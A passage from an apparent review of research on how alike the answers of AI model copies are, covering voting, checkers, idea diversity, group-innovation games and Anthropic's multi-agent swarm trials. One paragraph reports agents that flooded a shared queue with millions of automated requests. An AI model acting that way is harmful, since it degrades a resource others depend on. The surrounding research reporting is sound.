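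One theoretical paper, *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), argues that every gain in first-attempt accuracy comes with a loss of coverage. In its model, training only changes how often the AI uses each of a fixed set of strategies, so the AI cannot learn a new one. The experiments favour the weaker conclusion that narrowing is a common side effect of training small models repeatedly on a limited set of problems, and that developers who care about coverage can avoid much of it.

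### Voting when there is no checker

Without a checker, a correct answer among many attempts is of little use. The usual substitute is a vote, which returns the most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a problem 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time. Twenty attempts will include a right answer with 99.9% probability, but as the number of attempts grows, the vote becomes certain to pick the wrong one, which is worse than relying on a single attempt. If no wrong answer came up more than 10% of the time, the same 30% would be enough for the right answer to win the vote.

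A vote therefore picks the model's most common answer, whether or not it is right. In the 256-attempt data, Bay and Yearick found a correct answer among the attempts for 88% of problems, but the vote was right for only 45% and barely improved after about 64 attempts. More than half of the vote's successes were on problems that the model got right less than half the time, where the correct answer could still be the most common because the wrong ones were scattered. The gap was smaller with a stronger model and easier problems. Llama-3-8B's 10,000 attempts included a correct answer to practically every problem on a school-level test, and the vote was right on 87%.

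Another substitute for a checker is a reward model, a second model that scores the answers. A perfect scorer would pick a correct answer whenever there was one, but the reward models in use do not. In Brown and colleagues' experiments with harder mathematics problems, going from 100 to 10,000 attempts raised coverage from 82.9% to 98.4%. The best result from voting, a reward model or both together rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%. Without a checker, then, the limit that applies to averages applies to copies again.

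### Where cheap checkers exist

Formal mathematics has the best checkers, although someone still has to check that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Software has test suites, and other tasks with measurable results, such as making a program faster, allow similar checks. Numerical problems on benchmarks have answer keys only because somebody already knows the answers, so a key can measure coverage in an experiment but can't help with an open question.

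Most other work has no quick, inexpensive checker. A laboratory can test a proposed drug or material, but each trial takes time and money, so testing a million candidates would be slow and expensive. People disagree about what makes one essay, business strategy or research plan better than another, and the consequences may take years to appear.

Even the checkers for software make mistakes. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite had tests that gave inconsistent results for the same solution. In the competitive programming set, 35 of 122 problems had tests that rejected solutions listed as correct. Rejecting a good answer wastes attempts, but accepting a bad one becomes a more serious problem as the number of attempts grows. If a model solves a problem once in a million attempts and the checker wrongly accepts one bad answer in 10,000, it will accept about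 100 wrong answers for each right one.

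## Whether one model's open-ended answers vary enough to count as separate ideas

A checker can only choose among the answers it receives. If copies all use the same method on a mathematics problem, some may still carry it out correctly while others make mistakes. But a request for a product idea or a slogan has many good answers, and the copies explore them only if they propose different things.

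### Repetition within and across models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Artificial Hivemind* with requests from real users. They extracted 26,070 requests with no single right answer from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, and chose 100 for their main tests. More than 70 models each answered all 100 requests 50 times at a temperature of 1.0.

To compare the answers, they used an embedding model, which turns a text into a vector (a list of numbers) so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. For two texts with vectors *a* and *b*, the measure is the cosine of the angle between them:

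similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

The similarity score is 1 if the vectors point the same way and close to 0 if the texts have nothing in common. Randomly paired answers from the whole collection scored between 0.1 and 0.2. Among the 25 models that Jiang and colleagues describe in detail, a model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases.

Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from rival companies in China and the United States, shared whole phrases in their descriptions of an iPhone case. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page.

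In the best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked the 25 models for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the embeddings of the 1,250 answers in two dimensions, they saw two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

### The missing baseline

Answers to the same request share a topic, a vocabulary and usually a format, so they will look more alike than answers to unrelated requests do. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, argue that a fair baseline must consist of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and one that calls it a thief. They measured the similarity of such pairs in the original answers of 43 models. The median was 0.70 when a language model sorted the answers by idea and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm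 did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, so a score that high does not show that two answers express the same idea.

Part of the original finding holds up under this test. In *Artificial Hivemind*, same-request pairs had similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as different-idea pairs. Schaeffer and colleagues also collected new answers from 15 models and found that answers from the same model had an average similarity of 0.805, about what Jiang and colleagues had reported.

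The new set included 750 metaphors about time, 50 from each model. Schaeffer and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 read every answer and record what it compared time to. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers, a sculptor in 18.4%, a pickpocket in 16.4% and a weaver in 13.6%; some answers included several comparisons. Of 2,150 original answers, 90.2% included rivers and 3.3% included weaving. The answers therefore had one dominant metaphor and many rare ones, rather than two clusters.

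Even with that correction, the answers are not very varied. Schaeffer and colleagues used the entropy of the metaphors' shares to calculate how many equally common metaphors would produce the same variety. The result was 6.2 for the whole set, but 132 answers had offered several metaphors to choose from. Among the 617 that committed to one, the result was 1.9, and 85% chose the river. Two of those 617 answers picked at random would both use the river about 72% of the time.

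Time was also among the least varied of the twelve topics that Schaeffer and colleagues tried. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for about 48% of the answers that the labelling model could classify.

Neither study established whether people's answers would vary more. People have compared time to a river since at least Heraclitus, and they might choose that comparison just as often as models do. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online, but left those answers out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

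### Models and people in 13 languages

Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026), in *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, took 390 open-ended prompts in 13 languages from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations written by volunteers. Most of the prompts had about three human answers. The researchers then had 23 openly available models answer each prompt 50 times.

| Two answers to the same prompt from | Average similarity |
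|---|---|
| the same model | 0.857 |
| two different models | 0.750 |
| two different people | 0.657 |

The models' answers were about four times as long as the human ones, which could affect the scores, so Davey and colleagues also measured how many four-character sequences two answers shared in their first 500 characters. Two answers from one model overlapped by 27%, compared with 13% for answers from two people, so the gap does not depend on length or on the embedding model.

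One model's 50 answers are not quite comparable to single answers from three people, since nobody asked the same person 50 times. But this is the relevant comparison for a population of copies, because the copies would replace different people. Comparing different models with different people is more even, and the models' answers were more alike than the people's in every language except Basque. Some of the smallest models seemed varied in Basque and Japanese only because they wrote incoherent text.

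### Why the answers converge

Jiang and colleagues suggest that models from different companies resemble one another because they were trained on overlapping data, including text written by other models. Nobody has fully traced the causes, partly because companies do not publish their training data.

In *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models*, Deng, Brucks and Toubia (2026) offer an explanation for why a single model repeats ideas. Each person knows a small and unusual part of what humanity knows, so a birdwatcher and a software engineer start from different places when asked for a fitness product idea. Training combines all that knowledge in one probability distribution, and every new session starts from it.

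The preference training that raised the correlation between copies' errors in the Tulu models also seems to narrow the distribution of answers further, by drawing a model towards those that people on average prefer. Jiang and colleagues found a possible cause in the reward models that guide this training. They had 25 people rate each of 750 answers, and the reward models' scores matched their ratings less well among answers that people considered about equally good. Training with such scores could arbitrarily push a model towards one of several equally good answers.

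Davey and colleagues found that the gap in variety between models and people was larger in languages that a model translated well. The gap was about 0.036 wider for each standard deviation of better translation, compared with an average gap of 0.20. They did not change the models' training, so this doesn't show that competence itself reduces variety.

It isn't clear whether newer models give more varied answers than older ones. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity*, Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues (2026) asked models for long lists of products for college students, and most later models gave more varied lists than the original GPT-4. One exception was o3-mini, which kept proposing desk organisers. Deng and colleagues instead compared answers across separate sessions and found that the newer GPT-5.6 Sol repeated itself more than GPT-4o.

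### Raising the temperature and asking for a spread

A model gives each possible next token a score *z*, and the token's probability is proportional to e^(*z*/*T*), where *T* is the temperature. Raising *T* reduces the leading token's advantage, but that advantage can be very large. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a model should have chosen evenly among options, more than 94% of calls gave the same one. In some cases that option's score was over 14 points ahead. A 14-point lead makes an option about 1.2 million times as likely as its rival at *T* = 1, and it is still about 1,100 times as likely at *T* = 2. Reducing the ratio to two to one would take a temperature of about 20.

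Raising a model's temperature can garble its text before its ideas become as varied as people's. Deng and colleagues sorted ideas for fitness products by purpose, appeal and form. Raising GPT-4o's temperature from 1.0 to 1.5 increased the number of different combinations among 990 ideas from 89 to 97, while people reached 209. At 2.0, much of the output was too garbled to classify. Jiang and colleagues kept text coherent at that temperature with a method called min-p, which excludes tokens far less likely than the most likely one, but 61% of the similarity scores still exceeded 0.8.

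A model gives more varied answers when one session produces many of them, because it can see what it has already proposed. Terwiesch and colleagues measured diversity as one minus the average similarity between ideas. GPT-4o scored 0.679 when it wrote ideas in lists of 100, but only 0.452 when each idea came from a separate session. People scored 0.773. Copies that work separately are like those separate sessions, so each is likely to give the same answer as the others.

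Verbalized sampling means asking a model to list possible answers with a probability for each. The title of *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* suggests that a model can often describe a range of answers that it fails to produce across separate calls. One copy could write such a list and give each of the other copies a different answer from it.

Telling a model to make its ideas more different has mixed results. Deng and colleagues had GPT-4o draft ten short titles, revise them to be more distinct and then write out the ideas, which raised the number of combinations from 89 to 162. A similar procedure did not help people. But when Terwiesch and colleagues told GPT-4o to make each idea bolder, and then bolder again, diversity fell to 0.575, as GPT-4o added a scent to many of the products.

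Schaeffer and colleagues tried five prompts that asked for creative or unexpected metaphors. All five spread the embeddings out more, and the most effective ones reduced the most common idea's share from 48% to about 35%. The number of ideas, measured by entropy as before, rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could have been chance. More answers were also impossible to classify, so much of the added variety may have been in the wording.

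### Equal numbers of people and sessions

Deng and colleagues provide the closest comparison between a population of copies and a population of people. They asked 99 people and 99 separate model sessions to propose ten fitness products each, one product at a time, with nearly the same instructions. To keep AI-written answers out of the human sample, they excluded people who spent more than a tenth of the session away from the survey page.

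They counted distinct ideas by linking any two whose embeddings had a similarity above 0.8 and treating each linked group as one idea.

| Measure | 99 people | 99 sessions of GPT-4o | 99 sessions of GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct ideas, share of 990 | 98.8% | 47.8% | 36.6% |
| Combinations of purpose, appeal and form | 208 | 89 | 68 |
| Categories covered by ten participants' first ideas | 14.3 | 8.7 | 4.2 |

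The share of distinct ideas falls as sessions are added, because repeats accumulate. Among 100 ideas from ten participants, 99% were distinct for people and 86% for GPT-4o. A figure for 990 ideas probably understates the duplication among a million.

Embedding similarity can also reflect wording rather than meaning. In an example from Deng and colleagues, two human suggestions to eat more fruit had a similarity of only 0.37, while the model's smart kettlebell and smart jump rope had 0.71. The combinations are a useful check because they depend on what a product is and does. Across 99 sessions, GPT-5.6 Sol covered 68 combinations, only slightly more than the 59 that ten people covered on average.

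Most of the shortfall arises between sessions, which started with very similar ideas. Within a session of ten ideas, GPT-4o added new categories at almost exactly the same rate as a person. Every idea belongs to three categories, one each for purpose, appeal and form, so ten identical first ideas would cover three categories. Ten first ideas from GPT-5.6 Sol covered 4.2. Giving each session a different persona removed most of this gap.

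### What counts as a separate trial

For invention, two attempts are separate trials to the extent that one can succeed when the other fails. By this standard, a new wording of the same metaphor adds nothing unless the wording is the product. A different idea usually adds something, but different ideas can still fail for the same reason. For example, a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope may both fail because customers don't want another app.

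The same idea can also deserve several attempts. Suppose that an idea is workable with probability 0.2, and that a copy trying a workable idea carries it out successfully with probability 0.1. Fifty copies could divide their efforts in several ways:

| How 50 copies divide their attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| All 50 try one idea | 20% |
| Ten copies try each of five ideas | 50% |
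| Each tries a different idea | 64% |

This assumes that the ideas are equally promising and succeed or fail independently. If every copy tries the same idea, extra copies can make up for bad execution, but the chance of success never exceeds the 20% chance that the idea works at all. Repetition is therefore less of a problem in mathematics, where copies may fail many times with a known method before one succeeds, than in product design, where the main uncertainty is whether anyone wants the product.

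A population can also compensate for low variety with better ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues asked young Americans how likely they were to buy the products described in 200 student ideas from 2021 and 200 ideas from GPT-4. The average likelihood was 40% for the students' ideas and between 46% and 49% for GPT-4's, and 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas came from GPT-4. Those ratings measure stated interest, not sales, and nobody tested whether similar ideas would succeed or fail together.

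Generating more ideas covers more of the space of possible ideas, but slowly. When Terwiesch and colleagues increased the pool from 100 GPT-4o ideas to 1,000, the average distance from a student's idea to the nearest AI idea, measured as one minus their similarity, fell from 0.546 to 0.478. For the student idea hardest to match, it fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. Student ideas far from any AI idea tended to interest buyers less, so much of what the model missed had little value by that measure. But Terwiesch and colleagues also found that students and GPT-4 produced exactly the same number of ideas that scored above the median for both novelty and buyers' interest.

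## Groups of language models on invention tasks designed for people

The members of a population cannot build on one another's answers, however varied, unless they see each other's results. When they do, they risk losing that variety as everyone adopts the first good solution. Researchers have studied this trade-off in games where groups of people invent things step by step, and since 2024 they have run similar games with language models.

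### What group size and contact did for people

*Bigger groups mean complex cultures* (Yong, 2013) describes an experiment on group size by Maxime Derex and colleagues at the University of Montpellier. The researchers had 366 male students play a computer game in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. The students watched videos on how to make an arrowhead and a fishing net, then had 15 rounds to make one or the other. Nets were harder to make but could earn more points. After each round, players saw their groupmates' scores and could study the steps behind one design.

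Most copies were worse than the originals. But a larger group was more likely to include someone who matched or improved on the design, and the others could copy that person, much as in Henrich's model. By the end, the larger groups were more likely to still be making nets, and they had improved the arrowheads. In the smaller groups, the arrowheads never improved and the nets became simpler. *Bigger groups make better tools* (Science News Explores) reports that groups of 8 and 16 did about equally well.

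Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data and argued that larger groups had done worse. In *Derex et al. reply* (2014), the original team estimated that a player alone would have a 20% chance of making nets in the last round. The coverage formula gives the probability that at least one of *n* such players makes nets as 1 − 0.8^*n*, which is 36% for two players, 83% for eight and 97% for sixteen. The groups' results did not differ significantly from this prediction, and an individual's chance of making nets did not vary significantly with group size. Larger groups may therefore have kept the net because more people tried to make it. Derex and colleagues replied that they would expect group size to matter mainly in this way.

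More people do not always produce better results. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution* (Fay, De Kleine and colleagues, 2019), successive "generations" of participants built paper planes, and flight distance improved most in the smaller populations.

In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) kept the number of attempts constant and changed only who could see whom. They put 144 students into 24 groups of six and gave each student 72 trials to develop a three-ingredient remedy for an imaginary virus. The six initial ingredients allowed 56 combinations, two of which unlocked a new ingredient, A1 or B1. A1 led to A2 and then A3, while B1 led to B2 and then B3. To get further, a player had to combine A3 with B3, so a group needed to follow both paths.

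In half the groups, all six players saw one another's remedies after every trial. The other groups consisted of three pairs, and for the first 36 trials each player saw only their partner's remedies. After that, players took turns visiting another pair for three trials.

| Ingredients discovered | Fully connected groups | Partly connected groups |
|---|---|---|
| A3 | 50% | 91.7% |
| B3 | 33.3% | 66.7% |
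| Both | 0% | 58.3% |

All seven groups that found both ingredients went on to combine them. The fully connected groups were ahead at first. In almost 70% of cases, their players adopted a useful new ingredient within two trials of its discovery, so everyone soon followed the same path. Once they had high scores on that path, starting again on the other one was unattractive. These groups found their best remedy after an average of 35 trials, less than halfway through the game.

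### Fast spreading against lasting variety

Separation preserves variety only if ideas spread between subgroups more slowly than the subgroups produce them. In two of Derex and Boyd's partly connected groups, the pairs started on different paths, but the less successful pairs learned of a better remedy through visits, and each group ended up on a single path. But small, isolated groups come up with fewer improvements and, outside the laboratory, can lose skills. *Divide and conquer* (Derex, Perreault and Boyd, 2018) concludes that cultural accumulation is greatest when populations are neither fully connected nor too fragmented.

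The best level of connection also depends on the goal. In the simulated networks of *Mutual benefits of social learning and algorithmic mediation for cumulative culture*, adding links always raised the level of development the population reached but steadily reduced the number of different innovations. The average payoff was highest at an intermediate number of links.

An earlier experiment by Mason and Watts seems to contradict Derex and Boyd. Sixteen people searched a two-dimensional map for the point with the highest payoff, and they did better in networks where information had fewer steps to travel. Derex and Boyd point out that a player could reach any point on that map in one move, so a group stuck on a low peak could still leave it. In Derex and Boyd's game, players could reach the best remedies only through earlier inventions, as is usual with technology.

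### A game of combining things

To test whether language models behave similarly, researchers have mostly used Little Alchemy 2, a video game in which players combine elements to make new ones. Players start with air, earth, fire and water. Water and fire make steam, which players can combine with other elements. Some inventions require items from two separate chains of combinations. For example, one chain leads to scissors and another to sheep, and a player needs both to make wool, just as the students needed both A3 and B3.

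Players of the game combine pairs of elements to make new ones. It has 720 elements, and only 3,452 of the 259,560 possible pairs (1.3%) produce anything, so a good player looks for elements that lead to many others. Combining "human" with other elements leads to 83 new ones, for example, but "alien" leads to only one. *Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) compared models playing alone with data from 29,493 people. In 500 attempts, people found 42 elements on average, GPT-4o found 35, and OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons before answering, found 177. Adding randomness by raising the temperature made the other models repeat themselves less, but most of the new combinations they tried produced nothing, which suggests that chance variation alone helps little in this game.

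The game is popular and its recipes are easy to find online, so a model may remember some of them from training instead of working them out, which would weaken the game as a test.

### Six copies of GPT-3.5

*Collective Innovation in Groups of Large Language Models* (Nisioti, Risi and colleagues, 2024) was the first test of groups. Six copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo played for 200 rounds. Each copy's prompt listed its elements, the combinations it had tried, and the successes and failures of the copies it was connected to. All six started with the same elements and ran at a temperature of 1.0, so they differed only because of chance and its later effects.

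Nisioti and colleagues compared a fully connected group with one made up of three pairs, whose members occasionally visited another pair for 50 rounds. They found no difference. The copies were slow to use one another's recipes, and the backlog of elements they could have made this way grew as the game went on. The delay was longer in the fully connected group, perhaps because its prompts were longer.

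The researchers then changed the software so that each new element went straight into the inventory of every connected copy. With this change, the group of pairs did better than the fully connected group, and groups did better than a single copy. The paper's main finding, that partial and changing contact is best for language models too, thus depends on copying done by the software rather than by the models. The comparison with a single copy is also weak evidence about cooperation, because six copies make six times as many attempts. Nisioti and colleagues did not try other group sizes, so their results don't show how invention grows with *N*.

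GPT-3.5 also had trouble planning. When asked to make a particular element, it succeeded about 90% of the time if one step was enough, but much less often if it had to make another element first. In the open-ended game, a single copy did no better than a player choosing at random. Llama 2 kept repeating combinations and found only six elements on average, so Nisioti and colleagues left it out of the group tests.

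These errors are better evidence about the models of 2023 than about copies in general, but the effect of the copying mechanism is more informative. The mechanism reduced the loss in copying, Henrich's α, to zero, and who was connected to whom mattered only after that. Before then, poor copying had kept even the fully connected group from converging quickly. *Collective Cognition in Hybrid Groups* (2026), a review of research on groups of people and AI agents, likewise concludes that imperfect copying slows convergence and preserves exploration, though it can also spread distorted information. Newer models read other agents' notes far more reliably than GPT-3.5 did, so groups of them are probably at greater risk of settling on one path.

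### Copies that start in the same place

A network cannot preserve differences that its members never had. In *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026) had sixteen copies of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, play Mason and Watts's map game. In each of 15 rounds, every copy saw the earlier choices and payoffs of three others, then chose a point on a 101 by 101 grid. The study used the eight networks from the human experiment. Every member had three neighbours in each network, but the average distance between two members ranged from 2.20 to 3.87 links across the networks.

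With the standard prompt, the copies tended to start at the centre of the grid, and the shape of the network made no significant difference. The researchers then added a sentence to the first round's prompt telling each copy to pick its starting point at random. With this change, the copies earned more in networks with shorter distances between members, as people do. Adding the sentence also raised the group's payoff by more than three times the estimated difference between the eight networks. Every group made 240 choices, so neither effect came from extra attempts.

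Unlike people and Henrich's learners, the AI copies also tended to move towards their neighbours' positions largely regardless of how good those positions were. When members copy this way, contact makes them more alike without directing them to better solutions.

The effect of a communication network can also depend on the agents' instructions. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), groups of agents proposed ideas on 20 topics. When the prompts described the agents as senior researchers with strong views, changing the communication structure shifted the variety of ideas by 2.21 standard deviations. When the prompts made the agents less directive and more exploratory, the same change shifted it by only 0.25, which could have been due to chance.

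### Programs that decide what to share

A network fixes who hears from whom, regardless of what the members know. *Discovering Adaptive Transmission Programs for Collective Innovation* (Colas, Perez and colleagues, 2026) replaces the network with a transmission program, a short piece of Python code that runs after every round of the game. The program has access to each player's elements and past combinations, and it selects which combinations to send to whom. For example, it might send a recipe only to players who lack one of its ingredients. It can't choose the players' moves, and it has no access to recipes that nobody has found.

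Colas and colleagues mostly used simulated players instead of language models. The players follow a mathematical model of how people choose combinations in Little Alchemy 2, with small random differences from player to player. Ten players each make 150 attempts, and the group's score is the number of different elements that at least one player has made. Each player can take in at most 20 messages a round. Players who hear about an element can use it in their next attempt, but they must make it themselves to keep it. Since each player can add at most one element per round, sending everything to everyone gains little.

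The researchers used a language model, Gemini 3.0 Flash, to search for good programs. They started with five simple arrangements: no sharing, fixed pairs, pairs with visits, a random network and random messages from anyone. For the first 50 steps, Gemini wrote new programs after seeing these five. In each of the next 150 steps, the search picked an existing program, usually a good one, and showed it to Gemini with two programs from other lines of descent. Gemini then had to improve the chosen program or propose something fundamentally different. Each new program's score was its average over 30 simulated games, and the search kept every program that ran, even those that scored poorly.

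The five simple arrangements scored between 66 and 70 elements. Colas and colleagues ran the search five times, and the best programs from these runs beat the best simple arrangement by 33% on average and by up to 37%. Other fixed networks, including rings, small cliques joined by single links, and groups that alternated between working alone and sharing everything, also scored far below these programs.

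To see where the advantage came from, the researchers replayed the best programs' schedules with the same senders, receivers, times and numbers of messages, but chose the content at random. The average score of 100 top programs fell from 88 to 67, about what ten players achieved without sharing. The advantage therefore came almost entirely from players receiving content that was useful to them at that moment, rather than from the pattern of contact or the number of messages.

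Good programs tended to send recent discoveries, elements that few players had, and recipes containing elements new to the recipient. They also tended to send the same finds to many players rather than a different selection to each. Three of the five best programs divided the players into groups that shared mostly among themselves, and two of those programs increased sharing between groups later in the game.

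Colas and colleagues interpret this as isolating first and sharing later, as in Derex and Boyd's experiment, but their data only weakly support that interpretation. Across about 1,000 programs, those whose choice of messages made players' inventories slightly more alike early on, and slightly more different later, did a little better. Early isolation should instead have made the inventories more different at the start. The correlations were also only −0.10 and +0.12, compared with 0.64 for sending recent discoveries.

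The best programs kept their advantage when Colas and colleagues changed the players or the rules:

| Change to the game | Advantage of the best programs |
|---|---|
| 6 players | 17% |
| 20 players | 49% |
| Players that choose at random | 18% |
| Players that are language models | 16% |
| Each player starts with a different pair of basic elements | 20% |
| Only elements within three steps of the start | 12% |

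The advantage was largest with 20 players, probably because there was more to choose from while each player could still take in only 20 messages. This suggests that a larger population has more to gain from a good system for selecting what its members read. The result with language-model players, which were Gemini 3.0 Flash, is the only one in the study that bears directly on AI agents. All the tests used versions of one game with fixed rules, so it remains unknown whether the same programs, or the same way of finding them, would help with open-ended research. The programs need access to what every member knows, which is far easier to provide with AI copies than with people because software can read the copies' saved work.

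Individual ability may matter more than how a group is organised. Ten simulated players with the best program found roughly 96 elements in 1,500 attempts, while o1 alone found 177 in 500. The rules differed slightly, and o1 may have known some of the recipes, but no change in communication produced a gap this large.

### Whether isolated copies would take different paths

Derex and Boyd's pairs kept different solutions alive because they had happened to start differently. In three of the 12 partly connected groups, all three pairs followed the same path, so there was nothing to combine when they met. That is the share to expect if each pair had chosen its path by tossing a coin. If a pair instead takes path A with probability *q*, independently of the others, *k* pairs cover both paths with probability

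1 − *q*^*k* − (1 − *q*)^*k*

Copies of one model are likely to have a stronger shared preference than different people do, which makes *q* more extreme:

| Chance that a pair takes path A | Chance that three pairs cover both paths | Pairs needed for a 75% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 3 |
| 75% | 56% | 5 |
| 90% | 27% | 14 |
| 99% | 3% | 138 |

Adding isolated subgroups can thus make up for a shared preference, but many of the subgroups will duplicate one another's work. Nisioti and colleagues did not measure how often their pairs of copies took different paths. The pairs succeeded once copying was perfect, which suggests that the two copies sometimes took different paths by chance, but GPT-3.5's choices in this game were close to random. A more capable model is better at judging which combination is best, so its copies may well choose the same one.

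Isolated copies, unlike small human groups, don't risk losing the skills they started with. The main drawback of isolating them is that each subgroup has to rediscover what another already knows. Longer isolation therefore does less harm to copies than to people, provided that the subgroups explore different things. If they all take the same path, separating them only slows them down. A developer can avoid this by giving each subgroup a different starting point, as He and colleagues did with a single sentence, and some program-search methods keep separate subpopulations for the same reason. A swarm in which every agent reads one shared forum is closer to Derex and Boyd's fully connected groups, because findings can spread through the forum much faster than the agents produce new ones.

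## Swarms of identical agents that coordinate on shared work

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes groups of up to 80 agents that worked on software and other practical tasks. In the software trials, every agent in a swarm ran the same Claude model and could post to a forum that all the others read.

### A search that needs little coordination

Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt, which asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer. The agents reviewed one another's findings, and a separate agent decided which flaws were real and new. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that never communicated, each assigned a part of the code.

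| | Swarm with a forum | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws found | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Flaws per million tokens | 9.9 | 3.2 |
| Flaws per million tokens, core directories only | about 4.9 | 3.2 |

By the raw counts, the swarm found three times as many flaws per token as the independent agents. But Anthropic had sent the independent agents only to the core directories, which hold each project's main code, and roughly half of the flaws the swarm found were elsewhere. Without those, the swarm found about 4.9 flaws per million tokens, which Anthropic calls comparable to the independent agents' rate. The remaining gap could be chance, since the independent agents found only 21 flaws. However, the swarm's 27 million tokens include those it used outside the core directories, so its rate inside them was probably higher than 4.9.

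Much of the swarm's lead therefore came from its freedom to look where flaws were easiest to find. It is unclear whether the forum helped, because Anthropic did not run 45 agents with the same freedom but no forum.

The two searches had only 12 flaws in common, and Anthropic considers the searches largely complementary. However, the swarm found more than half of the flaws that the independent agents found, and missed only nine.

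### Building one product together

Agents that build one product depend on one another much more than agents that search for flaws, where an agent that misses something does no damage to the others' work. Anthropic had swarms of 10 to 80 agents spend 12 hours making a text-based fantasy game for people to play in a web browser. It tried five Claude models and three prompts: one told the agents to form teams, one specified the teams, and one made a single agent chief executive. The prompts made little difference, and all the games were bad. They ran too fast or too slowly for people, their interfaces were baffling, and they were very hard to learn.

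The models differed more in how their agents worked together. An agent proposes a change to the shared code in a pull request, and the change takes effect once someone merges it. Anthropic measured the share of pull requests that the swarm had merged by the end. It also measured code sharing. An agent's code sharing score is the average share of each of its files that other agents wrote, with more weight on the files it mostly wrote itself. An agent that wrote 90 of the 100 lines in one file and 10 of the 100 in another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18.

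Larger swarms merged a smaller share of their work, and the drop was steepest for the oldest models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. With 80 agents, these two opened 876 and 980 pull requests respectively but merged few of them. Their agents often made conflicting changes to the same files and then abandoned the changes. Larger swarms have many more pairs of agents that could conflict, with 45 pairs among 10 agents and 3,160 among 80.

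Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, but only because each agent kept almost entirely to its own files. Keeping to separate files avoids conflicts but gives agents fewer chances to improve one another's code. Sonnet 5, the newest model in the trial, was the only one to combine a high merge rate with more than minimal code sharing, though its sharing was still low. Since no swarm made a good game, the trial doesn't show how much this closer teamwork helped.

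### Facts that stay with one agent

Groups of agents can also fail to use what their members already know. Anthropic asked groups of four agents to discuss and then vote on a choice between two options, such as in hiring or buying property. The facts all four agents shared favoured the wrong option, while facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. Psychologists call this a hidden-profile task, and groups of people often fail it too.

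A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. In groups of Mythos 5 agents, a majority chose the right option in about 85% of 400 trials, compared with only 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. If a majority means at least three votes out of four, groups that voted by coin toss would have succeeded in 31% of trials, so groups of most models did no better after discussion than if they had guessed.

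These agents could talk freely, so a lack of connection was not the problem. Anthropic sees its results as matching a pattern in human groups, where people either never mention the facts that only they know or drop them once the others seem to agree. Mythos 5's score suggests that better models can largely overcome the problem even when all four agents have the same weights.

Sharing more information helps only if agents can tell good information from bad. In another test, an agent used reports from four scripted sources, one of which sometimes lied, to make decisions such as choosing a route. Newer models were better at discounting the liar. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. Anthropic warns that simply making agents more sceptical would help in this test but hurt in the hidden-profile one, where a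 group has to believe one member over an apparent consensus.

### Agents that make the same choice

In an early version of the game trial, 30 agents started at once, and 18 of them named their branch (a separate working version of the code) "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop where agents could choose any subject, several agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Other open-ended writing shows similar repetition.

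The same thing happened with whole projects. Anthropic asked the members of a swarm to work together and each create something impressive. Over half chose either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile its own code. They could have divided up the possibilities by messaging each other, but many chose similar projects and then ran into similar failures. This duplication does more harm than a shared branch name because the extra attempts fail together.

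Identical choices are especially harmful when agents compete for something scarce. In one trial, agents shared a queue with limited capacity and had no way to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117.

Anthropic expects agents in real-world use to vary more than this, because their different backgrounds will give them different contexts and some won't be Claude models. It still expects agents facing the same situation to act much more alike than people would. The examples have no human comparison groups, so they show that identical agents can converge this strongly but not how often they do.

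### How large populations settle on a convention

Copies that interact can develop a shared preference that no single copy shows at first. In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested four models by having 24 copies of each play a naming game. At each step, two randomly chosen copies each picked one of ten letters, gaining points if they matched and losing points otherwise. The copies remembered only their last five games and were not told that they belonged to a population. With three of the four models, all the copies were using the same letter by about the fifteenth round. Populations of 200 needed about as many rounds.

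Copies settled on some letters far more often than others, even with models whose copies had no clear preference in their first game. To find out why, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to two letters. A copy nearly always repeated a letter that had just succeeded and switched after a failure. By the third game, however, copies treated the two letters differently, even when their histories were identical except that the letters were swapped. These small differences built up as the copies kept playing one another.

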